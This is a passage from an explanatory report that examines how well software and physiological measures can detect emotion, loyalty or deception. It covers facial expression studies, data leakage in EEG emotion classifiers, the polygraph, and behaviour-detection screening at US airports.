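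Le Mau and colleagues measured this effect with photographs, taken from two books, of professional actors posing in response to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Some raters judged the emotion from the face alone, some from the written scenario alone, and some from both. Much of the emotion that people saw in the face came from the scenario. Ratings of the two together had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

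### Three kinds of ground truth

A vendor that advertises 90 percent accuracy has compared its software's answers with some ground truth. Three kinds are common for emotion, and vendors rarely specify in their advertisements which one they used.

| Ground truth | How developers obtain it | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's instruction | They tell someone to look angry, then film the result | The software recognises posed expressions |
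| An observer's label | They ask other people what the face expresses | The software agrees with those people |
| The person's own report | They ask the person in the film what he or she felt | The software can tell what people say they feel |

One system can do well on the first two and badly on the third. Imagine a program that calls every smiling face happy and every other face not happy. Its developers test it on actors told to look happy or neutral, and it gets 98 percent right. They then film 100 shop assistants serving customers, and 80 of the assistants smile. Observers looking at the pictures call nearly all of the 80 happy and nearly all of the other 20 not happy, so the program agrees with them 96 percent of the time.

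Finally, the developers ask the assistants how they felt. Of the 80 who smiled, 38 were happy and the rest were being polite. Of the 20 who did not smile, 6 were happy. The program is right about 52 of the 100 assistants, 38 who smiled and 14 who did not. A program that answered "not happy" every time would have been right about 56. These numbers are invented. Only the ground truth changed between the last two tests, while the pictures and the program's answers stayed the same.

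An emotion-recognition program's accuracy score can vary a good deal depending on who judges its answers and what they compare them with, even when the test uses posed faces rather than real feelings. In a small study of a commercial product, *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026) asked 40 young adults in Japan to pose positive, neutral and negative faces for 30 seconds each. For the negative faces, 85 percent of the participants agreed that the program's answer matched the emotion they had meant to express. A researcher who judged whether the answer matched the instruction agreed in only 70 percent of cases.

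The researchers also compared the program's answers directly with the instructions, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 for distinguishing positive from neutral faces, but only 0.15 for distinguishing negative from neutral ones, which is not clearly better than chance. People probably agree easily when asked whether an answer fits. None of these figures measures felt emotion, because someone can pose frustration for a camera without being frustrated.

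People's own reports are also imperfect, because people forget, choose the wrong word, or lie when the truth could hurt them. Barrett and colleagues would prefer to check a face against evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but they found that studies almost never do this. Brain and body signals are possible sources of such evidence, but they need validating too. For now, a person's report, given in private and with nothing at stake, is usually the closest available substitute for the feeling itself.

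### How often people show what they feel

Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, by the Association for Psychological Science's count, and set out four conditions for inferring anger from a scowl. Angry people must scowl often (reliability), and people who are not angry must rarely scowl (specificity). Both must hold in different places and among different people. Researchers must also have shown that the people they studied were angry.

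In their review, Barrett and colleagues counted a reliability or specificity of 70 to 90 percent as strong support, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary substantially between cultures, situations and people in the same situation. A scowl often means something other than an emotion, such as concentration.

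In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined earlier studies of the six classic emotions to measure how often each emotion occurs with its predicted expression. On average, the full expression appeared in only 13% of cases, rising to 23% when they also counted partial expressions, such as a lowered brow without the tight lips. The intensity of the emotion people reported correlated with the intensity of the predicted expression at 0.30 on average. The link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

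Le Mau and colleagues quote slightly different figures, probably from an earlier version of the same analysis. They report a mean correlation of 0.31 across 131 effect sizes from 76 studies with 4,487 participants, with the expected expression present in about 22% of cases. The differences are too small to matter here.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) accepted the numbers but rejected the conclusion. Their reply, *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, points out that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. The two teams mostly disagree about what to compare the number with. The comparison with social psychology is a good answer to anyone who thinks that faces and feelings are unrelated, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read one person's face, such as a company judging individual employees. A correlation of 0.30 accounts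 for only 9 percent of the variation (0.30 squared).

Le Mau and colleagues used photographs of actors to examine how well emotions predict facial expressions and how well expressions predict emotions. Actors scowled in about 30 percent of the photographs for anger scenarios, and half of all their scowls were for scenarios with some other emotional meaning. The expected expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were somewhat better indicators, with moderate reliability and specificity. Actors posing for a book may avoid obvious expressions, so the study could exaggerate how much expressions vary. But 30 percent is close to the rate Barrett and colleagues found across other research on anger.

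These figures give a rough likelihood ratio. Raters had classed 128 of the 604 scenarios as anger, so at 30 percent the actors scowled in about 38 of those. If half of all scowls came from other scenarios, there were about 38 more among the other 476 photographs, or 8 percent. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.08, or nearly 4, so a scowl is real evidence of anger.

Suppose that people in an office of 1,000 scowl at the same rates and that 20 of them are angry at a given moment. Six of the angry people would scowl, and so would about 79 of the other 980. A perfect scowl detector would flag all 85, of whom only 6 would be angry. The share of flags that are correct, called the positive predictive value, falls from 50 percent in the photographs to 7 percent in the office because anger is much rarer there, even though scowls are just as informative.

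Pleasant feelings are not easy to tell apart either. For 5 of the 22 positive emotions they studied, including admiration and awe, Manokara and colleagues found no distinctive facial movement. Smiles appeared in 81 percent of the clips about excitement and 80 percent of those about tenderness. The clearest sign was a raised cheek in clips about amusement, but it was only 28 percent more likely there than in the clips as a whole. The researchers had only ten usable action units, so they may have missed some differences.

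### What 45,231 reactions add

The strongest reply to the critics is a much larger study that did use people's own reports. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of subjects ranging from laughing babies to decaying animals. About 1,330 people took part in English and 61 in Japanese. Those who rated emotions chose from 34 words for what they felt. Some of the researchers worked for Hume AI, which sells a facial-expression model, so they had some stake in the result.

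Human raters and a neural network described each viewer's recorded face, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict how the average viewer felt about the video. Predictions from one person's face correlated with the average report at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers combined the faces of many viewers, the correlations approached 0.70 and 0.80.

Combining faces helps because individual quirks cancel out. Let s be the share of the variation in an audience's typical expression that one viewer's face captures. The share that N viewers capture together is then

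Ns ÷ (1 − s + Ns)

Cowen and colleagues estimated s at 14.5 percent in the United States and 3.1 percent in Japan. The table applies their formula to audiences of different sizes.

| Viewers | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 72% | 32% |
| 50 | 89% | 62% |

A film studio could therefore learn a lot by filming 50 people at a preview, but an employer who films one applicant is in the situation shown in the first row. Even the correlation of 0.26 is for predicting the average viewer's feelings, which the employer doesn't care about.

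That figure is low partly because people felt different things about the same video. If most viewers find a practical joke funny and one finds it cruel, that person's grimace would be a good guide to their own feelings but not to the audience's. When the researchers in this study, the largest on the subject, compared people's expressions with their own reports, about 70 percent of the variation that expressions explained was specific to the individual. They could not work out how accurately a face reveals a person's feelings, which is the question that matters most to an employer or a police force, because they did not know how consistently people reported those feelings.

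The study does contradict some strong versions of the critics' case. Facial expressions carry information about felt emotion, and about far more than six kinds of it. Participants reported 21 distinct kinds of experience, and at least 12 could be distinguished from their facial expressions. The study also challenges the idea that expressions mean very different things in different cultures. A model trained on American reactions had a correlation of only 0.01 when first tested on Japanese ones, but this rose to 0.67 after the researchers adjusted for how intensely people in each country moved their faces. Japanese participants mostly made similar but smaller movements.

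The results from Cowen and colleagues are consistent with the finding that an individual's face is an unreliable guide to emotion. They write that their results do not support the view that facial movements are "diagnostic of underlying emotional states", because people varied so much. Some very different feelings, such as sadness and anger, also looked alike and ended up in the same category. The researchers had also told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in early trials had held back. Someone sitting through a lecture at work gets no such instruction and may have good reason to hold back.

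### How well current software does

The best current systems match the emotion labels that observers give faces about as well as trained people do. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with eleven vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. The test used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (extreme).

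An earlier study with the same portraits concluded that such models were on average little better than guessing. But it often told the models to name exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected only three had to list 22 more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with those instructions and 0.432 with different ones, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked about one emotion at a time and used the probability the model assigned to "yes".

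The researchers focused on the five emotions about which the experts agreed most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. For these emotions, agreement between two experts was 0.468. Agreement between a model and an individual expert averaged 0.553, and all eleven models scored higher than the second expert. The average of three experts scored 0.563, and only one model clearly exceeded it. The result depends partly on how the researchers converted probabilities into ratings from 0 to 7. Without that conversion, only two models scored clearly higher than the second expert.

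Software can now judge expressions as well as a person can, at least for clear portraits and these five emotions. But the test measured how closely the models' judgments matched those of experts, not whether they identified what someone felt, because the people in the portraits don't exist. The experts often disagreed. They rated one portrait 7, 0, 0 and 3 for relief, and across all 40 emotions their agreement was only 0.202.

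Performance also depends heavily on the pictures. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, August 2026) compared eleven systems on four collections of acted expressions. The last two columns show how often the systems gave the emotion the actor was meant to portray.

| Collection | Material | Average of 11 systems | FaceReader 10 |
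|---|---|---|---|
| WSEFEP | Posed photographs | 74% | 96% |
| ADFES | Posed photographs | 75% | 99% |
| RAVDESS | Videos of actors speaking | 45% | 37% |
| CREMA-D | Videos of actors speaking | 36% | 15% |

The first two collections are easy because their makers designed them to be clear. For WSEFEP, they chose 30 people from 120 applicants, partly for how well they moved their faces, and kept the pictures that judges found most intense and agreed on most. In the videos, the expressions are milder and the actors' mouths also move as they speak. Happiness was still by far the easiest emotion to recognise, while fear and anger were among the hardest.

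FaceReader scored 15 percent, below the 17 percent expected from random guessing among six emotions. A technical problem probably contributed, perhaps because the researchers had joined all the clips into one long file for it to process. But the large drop is not unusual. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues describe earlier research in which an older version of FaceReader scored 97 percent on standard photographs and 31 percent on pictures taken in less controlled conditions.

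FaceReader's makers had reported 98.7 and 97.2 percent on the two photograph collections, and the new test roughly confirmed both figures. They were accurate for posed photographs, much as Workado's 98.3 percent was for academic abstracts. The videos don't test real feelings either, because actors performed them. Leading vision-language models would probably do better than the mostly small ones in this comparison, which could raise the average, but the test still wouldn't measure felt emotion.

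### Which limits better models could remove

Many of the errors above are engineering problems. Better software could cope with poor light and people talking, find action units that current programs miss, and stop favouring happiness over fear. It could also adjust for how strongly people in different countries move their faces, as Cowen and colleagues did. Hallmen and colleagues raised scores considerably just by changing how they asked the question. A forecaster should expect continued, and probably fast, progress on all of these problems.

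Other errors would remain even with perfect software, because people with different feelings sometimes make the same face. A program can do no better than assign each kind of face its most likely emotion. In the shop, 42 of the 80 smiling assistants were not happy, and neither were 14 of the 20 unsmiling ones. A program that detects only whether someone is smiling can therefore score at most 56 percent, by answering "not happy" every time, no matter how accurately it detects smiles.

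Finer detail can raise this limit if the faces differ. Suppose 40 of the smiling assistants also raised their cheeks, and 28 of those were happy, compared with 10 of the 40 who smiled with the mouth alone. A program that detected raised cheeks could be right about 28 of the first group, 30 of the second and 14 of the 20 who didn't smile, or 72 out of 100. But if the happy and the polite assistants moved their faces identically, no amount of training would enable a program to tell them apart. Nobody knows how high the limit is for real faces. The low correlations in existing studies don't show how high it is, because they come partly from crude measures such as the six prototypes.

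Developers can also give a program information from outside the face, such as a person's voice or situation. Le Mau and colleagues' raters relied heavily on the situation, and a program probably would too. It might then report what people usually feel in that setting. At a funeral it would report sadness and usually be right, but it could easily miss a mourner who is relieved.

People can also control their faces. If a shop assistant has learned to smile at every customer, or a pupil has learned to look interested, a camera may pick up very little that distinguishes real feeling from performance. People have more reason to learn this if they know someone is scoring them.

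## Brain signals and inflated accuracy figures

The brain's electrical activity is much harder to control than a facial expression, which is the main attraction of the electroencephalogram (EEG) and perhaps why the Hefei equipment included electrodes as well as a camera. Many published studies report that a program can recognise emotions from EEG with more than 90 percent accuracy. Accuracy is much lower in strict tests on new people, and most of the difference seems to come from how researchers run the tests.

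### How researchers build an emotion classifier

An EEG records small differences in voltage between points on the scalp. The electrodes pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of brain cells, along with interference from blinks, muscles, the heart and mains wiring. Emotion is only one of many influences on the signal, which perception, attention and memory also affect. The signal also varies a great deal between people, and even in one person from day to day, as Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*.

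Most researchers work with shared collections of recordings. For DEAP, one of the most popular, 32 people each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated their feelings after each one on scales from 1 to 9, including valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how calm or excited the person was). Researchers usually split each scale into two classes, often counting ratings of 5 or less as low and the rest as high.

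Researchers call the recording of one person watching one video a trial. They filter out some of the interference, cut each trial into short segments and reduce each segment to a few features, such as the strength of the signal in different frequency bands. A program then learns which features tend to go with which label, and the researchers test it on recordings they held back.

Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches a model in training. It makes the test unfair by inflating the model's score, and it can happen at every step.

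| Step | What the researchers do | How leakage can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Show people videos and label the recordings | The same videos, with the same labels, appear in training and in the test |
| Clean | Filter and rescale the signal | The averages used for rescaling include the test recordings |
| Cut | Divide each trial into segments | Segments of one trial end up on both sides |
| Extract features | Keep the features that best separate the classes | The choice depends partly on the test answers |
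| Train | Adjust the program's settings | The researchers keep the settings that do best on the test |
| Test | Score the program on the held-back recordings | The researchers save many versions and report the best score |

### Errors in 88 of 101 studies

Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, reviewed 101 studies of emotion recognition on DEAP, chosen largely for their high citation counts. They looked for four errors and found at least one in 88 of the studies (87 percent) and two or more in 46.

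The most common error, found in 58 studies, was to put segments of the same trial into both the training and test data. In 33 studies the researchers tuned the program's settings on the test data, and in 31 they picked features or models by their test scores. Of the 37 studies that reduced the number of features, 27 used the whole dataset to do it, including the test recordings, and only 2 clearly did it properly.

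Khan and colleagues had to judge most studies from their written descriptions, because only eight provided links to code or models. They counted an error when the wording gave them reason to suspect one, so some of the 88 studies may be sound. But they did not count studies whose descriptions were too vague to judge, and some of those probably had errors too.

Comparisons between studies were also unreliable. Khan and colleagues examined 21 studies that included a table of earlier results, and only four of the tables listed results better than the study's own. A reader who relied on these tables would usually think the newest program was the best so far.

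### Reading the mind of a watermelon

Khan and colleagues made these errors on purpose to measure their effect. They began with a simple program that finds the five training examples most similar to a new one and takes their majority label. Using whole trials, it correctly classified videos as pleasant or unpleasant about 53 percent of the time.

They then cut each trial into six segments, shuffled all of one person's segments and held back a fifth of them for the test. Accuracy rose to over 90 percent, and to nearly 100 percent with 60 segments per trial. But when they kept all the segments of a trial together in either the training set or the test set, accuracy stayed near 52 percent however finely they cut the recordings.

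If each one-minute trial is cut into 60 one-second segments and four-fifths of the segments go into training, a test segment will on average have about 47 of the other 59 seconds of its minute in the training data. Those seconds look much like it because the signal has slow changes that last longer than a second, and they have the same label because the viewer gave only one rating for the whole video. Accuracy jumps because the program can get the right answer by matching a second to its neighbours, without detecting emotion.

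Khan and colleagues confirmed this by fitting an EEG cap with 64 electrodes to a watermelon. They recorded it for over an hour, cut out 40 one-minute trials and gave each one a random label. There was nothing to learn, but shuffling the segments raised accuracy much as it had with people.

Tests with the watermelon also revealed two of the other errors. The table shows the accuracy with and without each error. Random guessing would be about 50 percent accurate on the watermelon.

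| Error | Recording | With the error | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using test data to choose features | DEAP, valence | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| | Watermelon | 64.0% | 47.0% |
| Using test data to tune settings | DEAP, valence | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| | Watermelon | 77.7% | 50.5% |

Luck is enough to produce the watermelon's 77.7 percent. Each of these tests used 12 of the 40 trials. A program that guesses at random has a 7 percent chance of getting at least 9 of the 12 right. If researchers try 20 unrelated settings, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one will do that well, and they can then report an accuracy of 75 percent or more. (Real settings often give similar answers, so it would take more than 20 of them.)

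### Recognising the video instead of the feeling

Keeping each trial on one side of the split doesn't solve every problem. In DEAP the labels come from the viewers' own ratings, but in some other collections researchers label the videos in advance. For SEED, 15 people watched film clips that the researchers had classed as positive, neutral or negative. The viewers also reported what they felt, but the labels don't depend on those reports. A program that can tell which clip someone is watching can therefore give the correct label, whatever that person feels.

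Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published programs for this shortcut. They used SEED and a larger collection, FACED, in which 123 people watched 28 clips. They used the programs' internal data to identify which clip a new person was watching, and were right 6 to 15 times as often as chance. In a version of the test with 24 clips, they were right 27 to 59 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for guessing.

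Xu and Plataniotis then retrained the last stage of each program and tested it on new people, first with clips from the training set and then with clips that were not in it. Accuracy was 2 to 44 percentage points lower with the new clips. The true effect could be larger, because the earlier stage of each program had already been trained on every clip.

The next table gives the results for telling positive from negative clips in FACED, where chance is 50 percent. For the last column, the researchers scrambled the training labels so the programs had nothing real to learn.

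| Program | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| DAEST | 82% | 61% | 60% |
| MSHCL | 76% | 74% | 58% |

Even with scrambled labels, the programs scored around 60 percent, because each one keeps the version of itself that does best on the test. The range of 2 to 44 points includes a correction for this, so it doesn't match the simple differences in the table. When tested on new people and new clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well with real labels as with scrambled ones.

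MSHCL is an important exception. It kept nearly all its accuracy on new clips and scored far higher than it did with scrambled labels, so it must have learned something more general than the individual clips. That could be emotion, or something that cheerful clips tend to share, such as lively music.

*Temporal Contrastive Alignment of EEG and Naturalistic Video* (2026) reports that a more elaborate method of matching brain signals to video beat simple linear decoding only on videos used in training.

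The same shortcut could affect any device that records people watching political material. Suppose a developer shows party members a stirring film about the party's history and a dull one about cement production, then labels every recording made during the first film "accepting" and every recording made during the second "indifferent". A program that only recognises which film is playing would score 100 percent, even on members it had no earlier recordings of. It would also label a secret critic of the party "accepting" during the stirring film.

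To find out whether the device measures anything about the viewer, the developer would need to test people who react differently to the same film and know how each of them reacted.

### What accuracy remains on new people

Kukhilava and colleagues reran four well-known programs under one set of rules, always testing on a person who was not in the training data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) did something similar with 17 programs in *LibEER*. The table shows some of the results beside a baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer in the training data. The baseline comes from Kukhilava and colleagues, and the two studies prepared the data differently, so small differences between columns mean little.

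| Collection | Classes | Four programs | Best of 17 programs | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP, valence | 2 | 51–53% | 58% | 57% |
| SEED | 3 | 46–55% | 64% | 34% |
| SEED-IV | 4 | 32–45% | 56% | 31% |

The measured accuracy of one program, NSAL-DGAT, depended heavily on the testing rules. Its creators reported 95.7 percent on new people in SEED. Liu and colleagues got 90.2 percent when they followed the original procedure, but only 64.4 percent under their own stricter rules, which required separate groups of people for training the program, choosing the best version and testing it. This left fewer people for training, which probably explains part of the drop.

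The programs clearly beat the baseline on SEED and SEED-IV but barely, if at all, on DEAP. Liu and colleagues think SEED's labels are better, because people find it easier to name an emotion than to place it on a scale. But SEED assigns its labels to the clips, and these tests used the same clips in training and testing, so some of the advantage may come from recognising the clip.

The shortcut may not explain everything, since MSHCL kept most of its accuracy on new clips in FACED. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Generative-Contrastive Representation Learning for Cross-Dataset EEG-Based Emotion Recognition*, trained programs on unlabelled recordings from FACED before adapting them to other collections. On new people, their best program scored 41.5 percent on the four emotions of SEED-IV and 35.0 percent on the five of SEED-V, against 25 and 20 percent for guessing. But the new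 people had watched the same clips as the people in the training data, so these scores don't rule out the shortcut either. The program based each answer on a single second of EEG, so combining the answers for a whole clip might improve its accuracy.

*Cross-subject generalization for EEG emotion recognition* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 83 papers on recognising emotion in new people. Reported accuracies range from about 52 percent to over 99 percent, but nobody has reproduced all these results under the same rules. Many of the methods also use the new person's unlabelled recordings in training. This is reasonable for a headset that its owner will wear every day, but it makes the task easier than judging a stranger straight away.

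EEG may therefore carry some information about emotion that applies to new people, though far less than the headline figures suggest. Most of these collections contain only 15 to 32 people, and Liu and colleagues think the shortage of data is limiting the programs' performance. Larger collections could raise accuracy well above the strict results.

### Whether skin conductance and heart rate help

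The Hefei equipment also measured skin conductance, and developers often add such signals to EEG. *PhysioSync* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on the DEAP dataset, with skin conductance helping most. But *Multiscale Temporal-Spectral-Spatial EEG Learning With Modality-Specific and Modality-Invariant Representations for Emotion Recognition* (2026) found that adding skin conductance alone did not improve accuracy on DEAP, while adding it together with eye and muscle signals raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points. On another dataset, heart signals and skin conductance together added about 3 points.

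These programs scored between 89 and 97 percent on DEAP from EEG alone, far above the results of strict tests on new people. Some of the gains may therefore come from leakage too. Skin conductance can drift slowly, which could help a program identify which minute a segment came from.

Other results differ on which signal is best. In *MAD* (2026), heart, eye and muscle signals combined did no better than EEG alone. *Adaptive Temporal Dynamics for Personalized Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes signals from the rest of the body as weaker than EEG, especially on new people.

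*Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (2026) found the opposite for arousal. It measured how often a program ranks a randomly chosen high-arousal moment above a randomly chosen low-arousal one. A program using signals such as heart rate and skin conductance scored 93.0 percent, one using EEG scored 85.2 percent, and one using both scored 94.2 percent. These scores came from training and testing on the same person.

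The disagreement makes more sense if the body's signals mainly show how excited someone is. They could then help detect stress or boredom, but they wouldn't reveal which emotion a person feels. A speech might make a supporter's heart race with pride and an opponent's with anger.

### Questions to ask about an accuracy figure

If a company announces that its headset recognises emotions with 92 percent accuracy, a buyer should first ask whether the program was trained on recordings from the same people it was tested on. If it was, the figure applies only to people who first sit for a session in which their brain signals are recorded and labelled, which a police suspect is unlikely to do willingly.

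The test material should be new as well. A headset that will monitor live lectures has to work with unfamiliar words and pictures, so a test on familiar videos is weak evidence of how it will perform.

The buyer also needs to know what score a program could get without looking at the signal. According to Kukhilava and colleagues, researchers have used seven different rules for dividing DEAP's ratings into high and low. If ratings of 5 or less count as low, a program that always answers "high" gets 56.5 percent on valence. If the cutoff is 4, it gets 72.2 percent. An accuracy of 70 percent would be respectable with the first cutoff, but with the second it would be lower than the score from always answering "high".

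Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal classes by averaging the program's accuracy on each class, so always giving the same answer scores 50 percent when there are two classes. In Khan and colleagues' properly tuned test of arousal on DEAP, ordinary accuracy was 60.7 percent but balanced accuracy was only 53.8 percent. Even a balanced score slightly above chance may be luck if the test was small. Khan and colleagues found seven studies with results too close to chance to rule out luck, and none of them reported this.

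Finally, the buyer should ask who chose the test set and whether the developers saw its scores before they finished the program. In *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Suo, Wang and Li (2026) measured the effect of saving many versions of a program during training and reporting the best one. For one program tested on the SEED dataset, choosing from 80 versions instead of 5 raised the score by 6.2 points on the trials used for choosing. On other trials from the same session, the score fell by 1.2 points, which is consistent with no change.

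Choosing among versions sometimes produces a real improvement. When Suo and colleagues trained the same program on one session and used a different session for choosing and scoring, 30 to 55 percent of the gain carried over to other trials. A buyer can find out how much of the 92 percent is real by testing the finished headset on recordings the company has never seen.

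## From emotion to loyalty or deception

Even if a headset passed that test and reliably detected that a party member felt proud during a film about the party's history, this would not show that the member is loyal. The member might be proud of a grandfather who fought in the war the film describes, or the pride might fade by evening or have no effect on what the member does next year. Nobody seems to have tested a loyalty detector against these possibilities. The closest task researchers have studied at length is lie detection, which is easier and has still had limited success.

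### From a reaction to an attitude, and from an attitude to conduct

An attitude is a fairly stable tendency to favour or oppose something. A single recording can't separate an attitude from a passing mood, because a party member who slept badly may be irritated by a speech that would have moved him a week earlier. A developer would have to record the same people many times over several months and check that the same ones kept scoring high. But people with expressive faces would also keep scoring high, probably even at a comedy, so the developer would need comparison films to show that the scores depended on the party and not just on the viewer's face.

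Predicting an official's conduct from his attitude is no easier. An official who resents the party may never act on it because he is afraid or has no access to anything worth leaking. Another may admire the party and still sell secrets to pay a debt.

Each step from facial expression to conduct adds error. If each step depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. In the research on faces, the correlation between reported emotion and the predicted facial expression averaged 0.30. Suppose that emotion during a lesson correlates with a lasting attitude at 0.5, and that attitude with later conduct at 0.4 (both numbers are invented and fairly generous). Facial expression would then correlate with conduct at 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.06, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in conduct.

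### Why nobody can mark the answers

To train or test a loyalty detector, a developer needs people known to be loyal and others known to be disloyal. The developer can't identify them by asking, because the disloyal would lie.

The developer could use known acts of disloyalty instead, but these are rare and people hide them. Suppose 1,000 of a province's 100,000 party members are disloyal and investigators have caught 50. The developer labels those 50 disloyal and everyone else loyal, so 950 disloyal members get the wrong label. A program that flagged exactly those 50 would get a perfect score while missing 95 percent of the disloyal members. It might also have learned only what makes people easy to catch, such as carelessness.

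A program trained on superiors' ratings of loyalty would learn whom the superiors like. Actors could play disloyal members, but the labels would then record what the actors were told to portray, as they do for posed faces.

Lies are easier to study because many statements are plainly true or false. If an employee denies taking a file home, a camera at the door may show whether they did. Researchers can also tell volunteers to lie and then test whether a machine can detect the lies.

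### The polygraph and the ten spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other physical responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used it to screen employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists, examined whether that screening was justified.

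None of the changes a polygraph records is specific to lying. An honest person who fears being disbelieved can show them too. The committee also cited evidence that truthful people may show the reactions expected of liars if others already think they are guilty, or if they belong to a stigmatised group.

The committee used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and only four went on to ask the kind of general questions that employers ask in screening. Examiners could tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". The committee thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in real investigations, and lower still in screening. An honest employee who is asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not be sure how to answer, because it is unclear what counts.

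The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. An index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. The committee thought a real polygraph would be less accurate than this. The results depend on how suspicious a chart must look for someone to fail.

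| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but it lets eight of the ten spies through. Passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9 percent correctly. A spy detector advertised as 99.5 percent accurate could therefore be nearly useless.

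Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but the committee pointed out that doctors usually have a better test for people who screen positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up test. The committee advised agencies that insist on polygraph screening to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for dismissal.

A different method, the concealed information test, looks for recognition instead of lying. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* (2026) describes how examiners show a suspect a series of words or pictures and record the responses. A burglar might react to a picture of the stolen necklace, while an innocent person would have no reason to single it out. This avoids some of the polygraph's problems, but it needs a fact that only the guilty would know, and there is no such fact for disloyalty in general.

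### Behaviour detection at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to find dangerous passengers by looking for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers working in pairs observed people in the security queue, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for these signs. The officers searched and casually questioned passengers with enough points, and those with still more had to talk to the police.

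By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million. The TSA had begun using it nationwide without first checking whether the signs identified dangerous people, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which combined the results of more than 400 studies, and found that people who judge deception from behaviour are right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference.

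The government's own test looked much better. It compared 23,265 passengers at 43 airports whom officers had picked for their behaviour with 71,589 picked at random. Depending on the outcome measured, the behavioural method was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger.

The GAO found several reasons to doubt this result. The officers knew how each passenger had been selected, so they may have searched the randomly selected ones less carefully. Passengers picked for their behaviour also started with more points, which made them more likely to be referred to the police and then arrested. Many of those arrests were for reasons unrelated to aviation security, such as drunkenness, old warrants or suspected illegal entry into the country.

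The last problem is similar to the one with loyalty. Terrorists are too rare to test the method on, so the researchers used fraudulent documents, prohibited items and arrests instead. A method might be good at finding nervous people with fake passports and still miss a calm bomber.

Officers also varied greatly in how often they referred passengers, from 0 to 26 times per 160 hours of work. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else the auditors examined. In a small study of a similar programme abroad, passengers picked for their behaviour were sent for questioning more often than passengers picked at random, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers of similar appearance. The officers had probably been reacting to how people looked.

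The TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reported that only three of the sources provided valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid evidence. Most of the sources were things like news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites.

The agency had been paying thousands of people for a decade to use a method it could not show was effective. This lack of evidence does not prove that every sign is useless, and the auditors did not claim that it did.

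### An automated interview at Europe's borders

The European Union put about €4.5 million into iBorderCtrl, a project that tried to automate this kind of judgment. Before their journey, travellers answered questions from a computer-generated border guard while software analysed their faces through a webcam. The software combined 38 measurements, mostly of the eyes and face, into a risk score for the human guard.

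The developers reported their own test in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018). They asked 32 people to pack a suitcase and answer 13 questions about it and about themselves. Fifteen told the truth. The other 17 used a false identity and had something forbidden in the suitcase, such as soap powder standing in for drugs.

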